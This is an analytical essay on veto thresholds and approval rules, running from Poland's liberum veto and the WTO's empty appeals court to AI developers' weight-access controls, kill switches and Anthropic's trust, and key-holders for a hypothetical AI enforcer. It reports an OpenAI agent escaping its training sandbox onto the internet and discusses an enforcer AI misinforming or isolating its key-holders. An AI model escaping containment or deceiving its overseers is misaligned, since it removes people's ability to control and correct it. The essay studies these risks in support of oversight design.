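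Foreign governments soon noticed how cheap it was to bribe one deputy. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one Sejm passed any laws. Russia and Prussia wanted a weak neighbour and worked to preserve the veto. Capture and deadlock were hardly separate dangers here, because under a unanimity rule, someone who benefits from the existing rules can keep them in place by controlling a single vote.

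Polish nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league whose assemblies decided by majority. A Sejm held under a confederation was free of the veto, and reformers used one to abolish the liberum veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country between them. Poland's small army and very powerful magnates also contributed to its fall, but the veto had kept the state from dealing with either problem for decades.

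### The WTO's empty court

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, is a current example. It had seven seats and needed three members for each case. When a term ended, the WTO's members had to fill the seat by consensus, so a single objection could leave it empty. According to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, arguing that the body's rulings exceeded what countries had agreed to. In December 2019 two more terms expired, leaving one member, too few to hear an appeal.

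All seven seats on the WTO Appellate Body are now vacant. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 members to start filling them. It has since done so for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. USTR says in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that its fundamental concerns remain unaddressed. Talks on wider reform continue, but in late October Trade β Blog gave them little hope in *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

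The WTO's founders tried to prevent a single country from blocking a judgment. Members adopt a first-level panel's report unless every one of them agrees not to, a rule called negative consensus. But a losing country can appeal first, and the report then waits for an Appellate Body that has no judges. At the February meeting, the United States itself appealed a ruling on its tax credits to this empty body. The founders hadn't given the appointment of judges the same protection, so control over appointments was enough to block the judgments.

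The American complaint may have some merit. If judges do overreach, WTO members can correct them only by changing or formally interpreting the rules, and members find it very hard to agree on anything. A country that can't amend the rules has a reason to use whatever other veto it holds. Some members, including the European Union, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, a workaround similar to the Polish confederations.

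An enforcer could avoid this failure by letting key-holders stay in office until somebody replaces them. But anyone who liked the current key-holders could then keep them in office by blocking every successor.

### Rules with more than one number

A single threshold applies equally to good and bad amendments. Designers have several ways to do better.

The parties could set a low threshold for stopping something and a high one for changing it. Buterin suggests letting any one council member delay withdrawals by a week or two, since gathering six of eight members may take too long in an emergency. But if each of seven key-holders has the illustrative 5% risk of coming under an attacker's control in a given year, there is a 30% chance that the attacker controls at least one of them and a 4.4% chance of at least two. Anyone who could pause enforcement repeatedly would in effect have a liberum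 veto, so pauses should expire automatically and nobody should be able to renew their own. A small number of people should be able to pause an amendment, because that leaves the old rules in force. Pausing enforcement should require more people, because two weeks might be long enough for a country to break a treaty.

Another option is to delay the amendment so that a second group can veto it, as ENS DAO's council can. This fails if too few of the group's members read pending amendments.

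A third is to require approval from two separate groups. Many legislatures work like this, and *The Bicameral Legislature*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, examines when it is worthwhile. In their example, 39,601 voters live in 199 equal constituencies. A coalition of 10,000 voters, a bare majority in each of 100 constituencies, can control a single house. If a second house has constituencies that cut evenly across those of the first, a coalition needs about 17,500 voters to control both, as many as it would need in a single house with a seven-eighths rule. No real country's constituencies are arranged this evenly. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that two houses have little justification unless their members are chosen on significantly different bases.

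The next table compares these designs with single thresholds. It uses the earlier figures and gives each group of seven its own 2% chance per year of an event that compromises four members. The single council of 14 is exposed to both events, each of which affects a different half.

| Design | Capture in a year | Deadlock or wrongful veto in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 2.0% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
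| 4-of-7, then a delay in which any 3 of another 7 can veto | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| Two groups, each 4-of-7 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| One council, 8-of-14 | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The two separate groups resist both capture and deadlock much better than 5-of-7, but the single council of 14 resists capture equally well and deadlock better. Most of the improvement comes from having more people, and splitting them up adds no protection against random theft. Separate groups make sense when the main fear is a faction, provided that different people choose each group. If one government appointed seven of the 14 and they voted together, they would need only one more vote under an 8-of-14 rule, but four from the other group if both groups had to agree. The drawback is that either group can block any change, so two groups with opposed interests may agree on nothing.

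The threshold could also fall with time. Ray and Saraswathi describe a company that needs two of three executives to approve spending, then any one of them after a year, and the chairman alone after five years. They found that a falling threshold beats a constant one if the owner's and the attacker's chances of having enough keys both decline over time. The owner's tendency to lose keys isn't enough reason by itself to lower the threshold. If the attacker's chances grow faster than the owner's decline, the threshold should rise instead. An enforcer whose key-holders kept the same keys for decades would probably be in that position, and a falling threshold would require the fewest keys when thieves had collected the most.

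## Approval rules at AI developers today

AI developers require staff to get a second person's approval for some actions. The strictest rules protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the finished system. These rules are mainly meant to prevent theft, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. They do much less to limit the developer's own leaders, who decide how to train a model, what to instruct it to do and when to release it.

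### Two people for the weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argues that advanced AI systems need "two-party control", and compares this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. No employee has standing access to critical systems. Someone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this control on every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and thought even small labs could manage it. It suggested that governments make two-party control a term of their contracts with AI companies before passing any law.

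Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes narrower measures, which the company put in place for the release of its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who wants access to the model's weights has to log in with a physical security key, explain why they need access, and get another person's authorisation at the time. The permission then expires automatically, unlike the forgotten one at Ronin. Anthropic also requires extra reviews of some code changes to the repositories that contain the weights and the security systems. Each change needs a cryptographic signature, and particular teams are responsible for the most critical parts.

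Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but a person who knows that Claude has already looked may look less carefully, as people did in the experiments on shared monitoring. An AI enforcer, however, shouldn't help approve changes to the code that guards it.

The strength of two-party control also depends on who picks the second party. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 colleagues can approve a request and each has a 2% chance of being someone who approves every request. If the employee can choose the approver, there is a 64% chance that at least one such colleague is among the 50. If software picks the approver at random, the chance of getting one is 2%.

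Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which could help even if both people are fooled. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days, giving somebody time to notice. In 2025 Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls in general.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists multi-party approval among the access controls on unreleased weights. It doesn't say how many people must approve or who they are.

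### Insiders and cloud providers

Anthropic says its 2025 measures are meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", meaning people who have no access to the systems that process the weights and can't request it. It puts "sophisticated insiders", who have that access or can request it, out of scope, along with states that target the company specifically.

Two-party control applies to exactly the people who can request access, yet the standard excludes them from the threats it is meant to withstand. The control probably helps against them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it helps enough. The company added the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month that it put the measures into effect, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

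The revised policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Critics later argued that Anthropic was breaking even this version by running its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They said a team at one of those companies, with backing from a senior executive, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.

Anthropic's staff replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud it uses. They said that theft by people at the cloud companies with authorised access to the weights was out of scope, because those people count as sophisticated insiders. They also doubted that executives at those companies would attempt it, which seems right because being caught would be ruinous. Others pointed out that good cloud systems are designed to stop even the provider's own engineers from reading customers' data.

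The critics' reading of the policy is more natural, though. The policy defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which few readers would take to include an executive at another company. An Anthropic employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

An AI enforcer would have the same problem, but worse. If it ran in a few companies' data centres, those companies could copy it or switch it off, and perhaps run an altered version, regardless of what its key-holders had signed. As at Multichain, the number of parties actually needed to change the system depends on who controls the computers as well as who holds the keys.

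### Stopping a model

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a sandbox, a closed environment used for training, and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online.

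OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers every research job in which a model produces output. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and if the system breaks down, the models stop too. The 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do, which may be much longer. Another rule limits that delay by halting a process that triggers an alarm if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

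An ordinary approval rule leaves things as they are when approvers don't respond, but this one stops the training run. That makes sense for a developer, because stopping a run by mistake wastes only time and money.

OpenAI also wants restarting to be harder than stopping. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. This requirement would make somebody write down why it is safe to continue, which would give a second approver something to check.

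### Releasing a model

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group is only advisory, so the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. eWeek reports that OpenAI has since called the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

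In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding back a finished model is expensive, so the decision is some evidence that the approval process isn't a formality. But it doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI's leaders wanted to release a model and the advisers didn't.

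Governments have begun to act as a second approver, mostly informally. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customer-by-customer approval of access. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), by August both OpenAI and Anthropic had to go through a nominally voluntary federal review whose details weren't public. Without published rules, companies can't tell what would count as a refusal, and the public can't tell whether officials are judging safety or something else.

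The European Union has firmer powers. Since August it has been able to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to its market and fine the companies, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. These powers could work as a veto only over sales in Europe, and a developer could still use its own model. The same article describes a US bill, supported by Lieu, that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. This requirement would be useful, but the companies would still decide when to use that ability.

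### What leaders can change

The rules for changing a developer's safety policy are usually weaker than the rules for accessing model weights. OpenAI's framework describes the procedure for changes unusually clearly. Several senior officials, including the head of preparedness, the general counsel and company executives, may propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes "for oversight" to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It publishes these changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them.

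The framework doesn't say that either board must approve changes. OpenAI can also make a change before telling the public, which is the reverse of a timelock. However, the framework exists partly to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, so OpenAI isn't entirely free to rewrite it.

Other developers' policies aren't much more binding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they generally include plans for internal and external oversight and for updating the policy, though the details differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The study notes that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but it found many commitments too vague to predict what a company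 would do or check whether it had kept its word. A second approver can't enforce a rule that vague, because almost any decision would comply with it.

Two-party control over weights stops a lone employee from copying the model, but it doesn't prevent an executive with the proper authority from ordering staff to change the written instructions that tell the model how to behave. If the staff comply, every signature and approval will be in order.

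### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The best-known body that might act as an outside key-holder is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

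The trust now has the right to choose four of seven directors, but it hasn't always had a majority on the board. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangement. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties, so the trust's side would have lost a vote that split along those lines. The vacancy, like the World Trade Organization's empty court, shows that a body that controls appointments also has to make them.

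Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October, four of the five seats were filled. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined since June. The other two trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describe how votes would be divided after the sale.

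| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors that the trust doesn't choose |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
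| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

If a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote their share, its votes sensibly divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so its relative power should grow as the founders leave.

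Who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been disputed for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. In 2026, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders do this without the trust's consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from that filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

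If that is right, the trust is a real check on the founders only as long as enough employees won't side with them. But the employees aren't very independent of the founders, who run the company that hires, pays and promotes them.

The trust also lacks the power an enforcer's key-holders would need, because it doesn't approve changes to Claude. It can choose the people who supervise the company, and Anthropic must give it advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If it objected to a change, it would have to act through the directors it chose or replace them, and by then the company might have made the change. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be what a company of this size needs, but a key-holder would need staff who could tell what a change to a model does.

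### Proposals to go further

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts with the danger that insiders could seize power, which present rules mostly don't address. The heads of an AI company or a government might make AI systems loyal to themselves, perhaps secretly. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any change to a model's instructions.

AI developers already have much of the technology needed to require several parties to approve changes to a model's instructions. Anthropic requires signatures on changes to some of its code, and a developer's servers could similarly refuse to run a model whose instructions lacked enough signatures. The rule would also have to cover training, because retraining can change a model's behaviour while its written instructions stay the same. It would need approvers whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Anthropic's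 Long-Term Benefit Trust could hold one signing key, and a government body or a rival developer might hold others, though a company would be reluctant to show a rival its unreleased work.

Requiring outside approval for every change to a model would be a considerable burden. Developers revise models often, and approvers who saw several changes a week might start approving them out of habit, as bank staff do. It would help to ask for outside approval only when a change affects whom the model obeys or what it may refuse to do.

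A more ambitious idea is to build the rule into the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding to each AI chip a second processor that checks how the chip is used, inside a tamper-resistant casing. Anyone can inspect the design, and its rules can be updated. If the processor accepted only updates signed by several states or firms, none of them could change the rules for everyone's chips on its own. This would partly solve the problem of the cloud companies, because owning the machine would no longer be enough to control it.

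These chips exist only as a design, while two-party access to weights and OpenAI's stop system are in use. The design also requires a great deal of trust in the manufacturer, who might build in a hidden way to bypass the second processor, as Pakistan feared with American locks for its nuclear weapons. And a state that was secretly exploiting a flaw in the processor could refuse to sign the fix.

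## Who would hold the keys to an AI enforcer

Suppose the founders of a new regime have AI capable of enforcing its constitution, and they want that constitution to outlive them. They build an enforcer that reads reports from across the country, decides who has broken a rule and directs the police. One of its rules bans private armies. The enforcer accepts a change to its rules only if seven of nine key-holders sign it.

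Several parties besides the nine key-holders could change what the enforcer does, though the founders might not realize this. The table shows how each could help a general who wants to keep a private army.

| Who | What they could do | Key-holders' signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any seven key-holders | Sign an amendment that exempts the general | Seven |
| Whoever appoints key-holders | Fill seats with people who will sign it | Seven, all from allies |
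| Whoever controls the computers that check signatures | Make them accept a false signature, or run an altered enforcer | None |
| Whoever supplies the enforcer's information | Leave the general's soldiers out of the reports | None |
| Whoever interprets the rules | Decide that the soldiers are security guards | None |
| The enforcer itself | Misinform or isolate key-holders who depend on it | None, if it only blocks amendments |

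Interpretation is especially powerful if one system does all of it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with complex goals would probably favour having a central interpreter decide what the goals mean, while supervisors check that every other system intends to follow the interpreter. This keeps different parts of the institution from interpreting the goals differently, but somebody who corrupted the interpreter would change every decision at once. To avoid this single point of failure, Finnveden and colleagues suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

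The enforcer's mistakes could mislead its key-holders. If it wrongly classed a mining company's militia as security guards, it would also leave the militia out when the key-holders asked how many private armies exist, and they would see no reason for an amendment. The key-holders would also be obvious targets for kidnappers, so the founders might have the enforcer protect them. It would then control who could visit them. Human inspectors and bodyguards would make the key-holders less dependent on the enforcer, but would also gain influence over them.

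### How five votes become seven

The founders also need a rule for replacing key-holders, and a careless one can defeat the seven-vote requirement. Suppose one of the nine seats, chosen at random, falls vacant each year, a successor needs five votes, and the departing key-holder still votes. A faction with five seats can then fill every vacancy with an ally, so it never loses a seat and gains one whenever an opponent leaves, until it holds the seven it needs.

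| Seats the faction holds | Chance of gaining a seat each year | Average wait for the next seat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 in 9 | 2.25 years |
| 6 | 3 in 9 | 3 years |
| 7 | 2 in 9 | 4.5 years |
| 8 | 1 in 9 | 9 years |

The faction therefore takes 5.25 years on average to reach seven seats, and 18.75 years to fill all nine. It has a 63% chance of reaching seven within five years and a 94% chance within ten. After that it can change any rule, including the one on appointments. The founders wanted seven people to agree before the rules could change, but in practice a faction that starts with five can gain the other two seats by waiting.

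This assumes that the faction always picks loyal successors. If each new key-holder instead has a 20% chance of joining the other side, the faction still has a 68% chance of reaching seven seats before it loses its majority.

The founders could bar departing key-holders from voting on their successors. If a member of the faction left first, the remaining eight key-holders would split four to four, and neither side could fill the seat alone. But there is a 4 in 9 chance that an opponent would leave first. The faction would then gain a sixth seat, and from then on it would always have the five votes it needed.

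A stronger remedy is to require seven votes to approve a successor, as for an amendment. A faction of five could no longer fill seats alone, but any three key-holders who liked the existing rules could refuse every candidate. If they did, only six key-holders would be left after three years, too few ever to approve an amendment or a successor. To prevent this, the founders would need another way to fill a seat when the key-holders can't agree.

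### Ways of filling a seat

Each of the usual methods gives somebody a different route to seven seats.

| Method | Who chooses | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-option | The existing key-holders | They know what the work requires | A majority excludes its opponents |
| Outside appointment | A president, court or other body | Key-holders can't entrench themselves | The appointer fills the seats with allies |
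| Election | The public or a smaller electorate | The people under the rules have a say | Somebody controls who may stand |
| Inheritance | Each key-holder, for their own seat | A majority can't take over the minority's seats | Successors drift from their predecessors' views |
| Lot | Chance, from a list of eligible people | Nobody can promise a seat to an ally | Somebody controls the list |

An outside appointer, such as a president, could start with no allies and still fill seven of the nine seats with them. If one random seat fell vacant each year, this would take about 12 years on average. With fixed nine-year terms, one ending each year, it would take exactly seven. It would be safer to have nine separate bodies fill one seat each, provided that no party could win control of most of them.

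Inheritance limits a faction better than its reputation suggests, because members choose successors only for their own seats. A faction of five whose members each name a loyal successor still has five seats a century later. The weakness of inheritance is that views can drift as seats change hands. If each successor has a 90% chance of sharing the predecessor's view of the rules, the chance that the view survives ten handovers is 35%. With one vacancy a year among nine seats, ten handovers of the same seat would take about 90 years.

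If the seats are filled by lot, the result depends on the list from which names are drawn. If 40% of the people on it support a faction, that faction will win at least seven of nine seats in about 2.5% of draws. With a draw every year, that is two or three times a century on average, and one such year would be enough for the faction to rewrite the rules. If the faction's support is 20%, the figure falls to about 0.03% of draws.

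A mixture of methods for choosing key-holders would probably work best. The key-holders could fill a vacancy with seven votes, and if they failed to agree within six months, the replacement could be drawn by lot from candidates nominated by several independent bodies. Whoever appointed the members of those bodies would still have some influence. In Iran, for example, the Supreme Leader appoints half of the Guardian Council, which vets candidates for the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the Supreme Leader.

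### Iran's appointment loop

Iran's Supreme Leader holds office for life unless the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, dismisses him. The constitution, available in English as the Constitute Project's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) 1979 (rev. 1989)*, connects the Leader to the Assembly through the 12-member Guardian Council.

1. The Leader picks six clerics for the Guardian Council. Parliament elects the other six members, who are lawyers, from nominees of the head of the judiciary. According to the Office of the Supreme Leader's *Leadership in the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the Leader appoints that official too.
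2. The Guardian Council supervises elections to the Assembly of Experts, and its clerics must approve the candidates.
3. The Assembly chooses the Leader and can dismiss him if he becomes unfit.

The public votes for the Assembly, but only after the Leader's appointees decide who can stand. The Middle East Institute reports that 510 people registered for the March 2024 election and that the Guardian Council disqualified 366 of them. That left 144 candidates for 88 seats.

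To amend the constitution, the Leader must propose the changes, a large council must draft them, and after he signs the result, a majority must approve it in a referendum. The Leader chooses ten members of the drafting council, which also includes the whole Guardian Council. Some provisions cannot be amended, including the leadership itself and the "democratic character of the government". But the Guardian Council decides what the constitution means, by a vote of nine of its 12 members, and can interpret the clause on democracy as allowing it to disqualify most of the candidates. Nine of 12 is almost the same proportion as seven of nine, but it protects very little when the Leader picks half the members and appoints the official who nominates the rest.

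In the first succession, on 4 June 1989, the Assembly chose Ali Khamenei as Leader before the rules allowed it. Ruhollah Khomeini, the republic's founder, had just died, and the constitution then in force required the Leader to be a *marja*, a cleric of the highest rank, which Khamenei wasn't. According to IranWire's *Pity an Islamic society*, the appointment was temporary until a referendum approved a new constitution, and the cleric who chaired the session proposed keeping this from the public. USIP's *The Assembly of Experts* records that the Assembly confirmed Khamenei again after the requirement was removed. The constitutional revision was already under way when Khomeini died, so the Assembly didn't invent it for Khamenei's benefit, but it appointed him without waiting for the rule to change.

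### The succession of 2026

American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026. A temporary council of three took over his duties the next day, as the constitution provides, according to the Associated Press' *Inside Iran's succession process* (2026). On 8 March the Assembly announced that it had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor.

Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards*, cite five Iranian sources who said that the Guards, the elite force that protects the regime, had pushed through the choice of the new Leader. One source said the Guards had threatened critics. The constitution gives the Guards no part in choosing the Leader, who appoints their commander. But when this choice was made, the previous Leader was dead and the Guards were running a war.

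Outsiders can't check the official account of the vote, and reports differ on whether the members met in person. One member of the Assembly said on state television that it had reached its two-thirds quorum, that 85% to 90% of those present had backed Mojtaba Khamenei, and that some members couldn't attend or hadn't heard about the vote. If only the minimum of 59 of the 88 members took part, he received between 50 and 53 votes.

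The five sources were anonymous, and some plainly disliked the result. The clerics may also have had their own reasons. *Iran’s Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next Supreme Leader* (Gambrell, Metz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that leading clerics wanted him to wage the war. But RFE/RL's *Iran Sends Message Of 'Defiance'* also reports that experts think the Guards have replaced the clerical establishment as kingmakers.

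The succession seems to have moved power within the regime without any change to the constitution. One of the sources told Hafezi and McDowall that the father had been able to rein in the Guards, and that they might now have the final say on major decisions. By July a group of military, religious and civilian figures was making decisions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), and it was unclear how much power the new Leader had. He still hadn't appeared in public by December, when an influential body of clerics declared him a *marja*. One of their reasons, according to Stephen's *Unseen for nine months* (2026), was that the Assembly had chosen him as Leader, so they were treating his appointment as evidence of his qualifications.

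The loop protected the elder Khamenei while he lived, since the people who could dismiss him had all passed a test set by his appointees. It didn't let him control what happened after his death, when armed men outside the loop could pressure the people inside it. In the founders' regime, the enforcer's machines would take the place of the Guards. If the machines followed only the rules, they wouldn't back a candidate of their own, which would be an improvement. But anyone who could command them during a vacancy would be in the same position as the Guards that March.

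### Doing without successors

The founders might decide to have no key-holders at all, so that nobody could capture a quorum. But then nobody could correct the enforcer's mistake about the mining company. Anyone who controlled the enforcer's computers, its information or the interpretation of its rules could still change what it did. People who found a rule intolerable would have no lawful way to change it, which would give them a strong reason to tamper with the computers or the reports.

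A fixed set of rules would also become less suitable as the world changed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution determined never to meet a dilemma it hadn't considered in advance could halt technological progress and all other change in society. The rules would then still apply, but the loss to society would be enormous.

Another possibility is key-holders who never die. Finnveden and colleagues think that medicine might eliminate ageing, or that computers might run detailed copies of human brains. But people who don't age can still resign, go mad or have fatal accidents. Suppose each of nine key-holders has a 1% chance a year of leaving for one of these reasons. If nobody replaced them, it would take about 38 years on average to lose three, and the remaining six could never approve an amendment. If they were replaced and successors still needed only five votes, the faction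 from the earlier example would take about 58 years on average to reach seven seats, instead of 5.25 years. That delay is useful but short for a regime meant to last for ever.

Key-holders who never die could also change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's values shift with new information, social pressure and their physical condition, as well as with age. If a bad group of key-holders got control, people living under the regime could no longer count on outliving them.

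### AI systems as key-holders

The most promising solution is to give the keys to AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing AI minds and starting fresh copies of them to judge unclear cases. These copies could also hold the nine keys. A fresh copy wouldn't grow old, and nobody could spend years befriending it. It could assess whether an amendment served the founders' purposes.

Nine copies of one system are a poor substitute for nine people, though. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of approving a certain bad amendment. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least seven of the nine approve it is about one in 39 million. If the errors come from a flaw that all nine share, the chance is still 5%. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a majority vote removes drift that is effectively random. Founders who wanted more protection could use systems from different developers,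 but these might disagree about what the founders meant.

Finnveden and colleagues observe that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one founder's brain could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. Restarting the copies for every vote would also raise severe ethical problems.

A fresh copy of the AI knows nothing about the present except what somebody tells it, so whoever briefs it has a lot of power. Finnveden and colleagues propose letting some copies advise on how to brief the others. This should help, but somebody still has to brief the first copies.

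It is also hard to say when an AI key-holder has gone wrong. The paper suggests one sign might be that a less informed copy, after hearing an accurate summary of the better informed copy's reasoning, is confident that the other copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken. This test would catch a system whose reasoning had led it to favour abolishing elections, but it might also catch one that had correctly learned that a founder's favourite rule was doing harm. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the line between drift and a proper response to new facts depends on the goal, so the founders would have to draw it in advance.

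Somebody has to decide who may alter the AI key-holders. If nobody can, any flaw in them is permanent, and the regime again has no means of repair. If a group of people can, those people are the real key-holders, and they need successors. Finnveden and colleagues also consider letting the AI systems test and approve their own replacements. This is co-option, so a flawed majority could choose systems with the same flaw.

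AI systems would be more useful as an additional check than as a replacement for the nine people. The enforcer could require seven human signatures and approval from a fresh copy of the original system, which would reject amendments that conflicted with the constitution's stated purposes. A human faction would then have to deceive or alter the copy as well as obtain the signatures. The drawback is more deadlock, especially over changes that the founders would have opposed but later generations badly need.

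### Whether discretion is a flaw or a safeguard

The founders and their critics can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether it is bad. Every arrangement that allows repair leaves someone with discretion, which then passes to successors who may see things differently.

Founders who want permanence would see this as the flaw that will eventually end their regime. Finnveden and colleagues explain why such a group might prefer to hand control to an AI system that mostly shared its values. The AI's values would have to be roughly right only once, whereas each human generation would pass its values on imperfectly. The argument has some force even for people with good values, since anyone who wants basic human rights to survive for a thousand years has reason to worry about the 35% chance of surviving ten handovers.

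For people who would have to live under the rules, the same discretion is a safeguard. An AI system that had perfectly enforced the US Constitution of 1789, with no amendments, would still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. The people who wrote it included a way to amend it partly because they expected to have made mistakes. Founders can't know in advance which of their rules are mistakes, so they can't make only the good ones permanent.

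The second view seems right for most rules, because later key-holders can usually reverse a bad amendment, while nobody can reverse a bad rule that has no key-holders. It is weaker for rules against disasters that can happen only once. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of weapons powerful enough to cause the collapse of civilization. If a quorum legalised those for a single year, there might be nobody left to restore the ban. A change to the appointment rule can also be irreversible, because a faction can use it to keep its seats permanently. The founders should therefore make that rule at least as hard to change as anything it protects.

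Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could first aim to be stable for a few decades, then extend that to centuries as people became more confident in its values. This would give mistakes time to show up. But whoever held the keys at the time would decide on each extension, and a faction that had spent those decades filling the key-holders' seats could vote to make its own version of the rules permanent.
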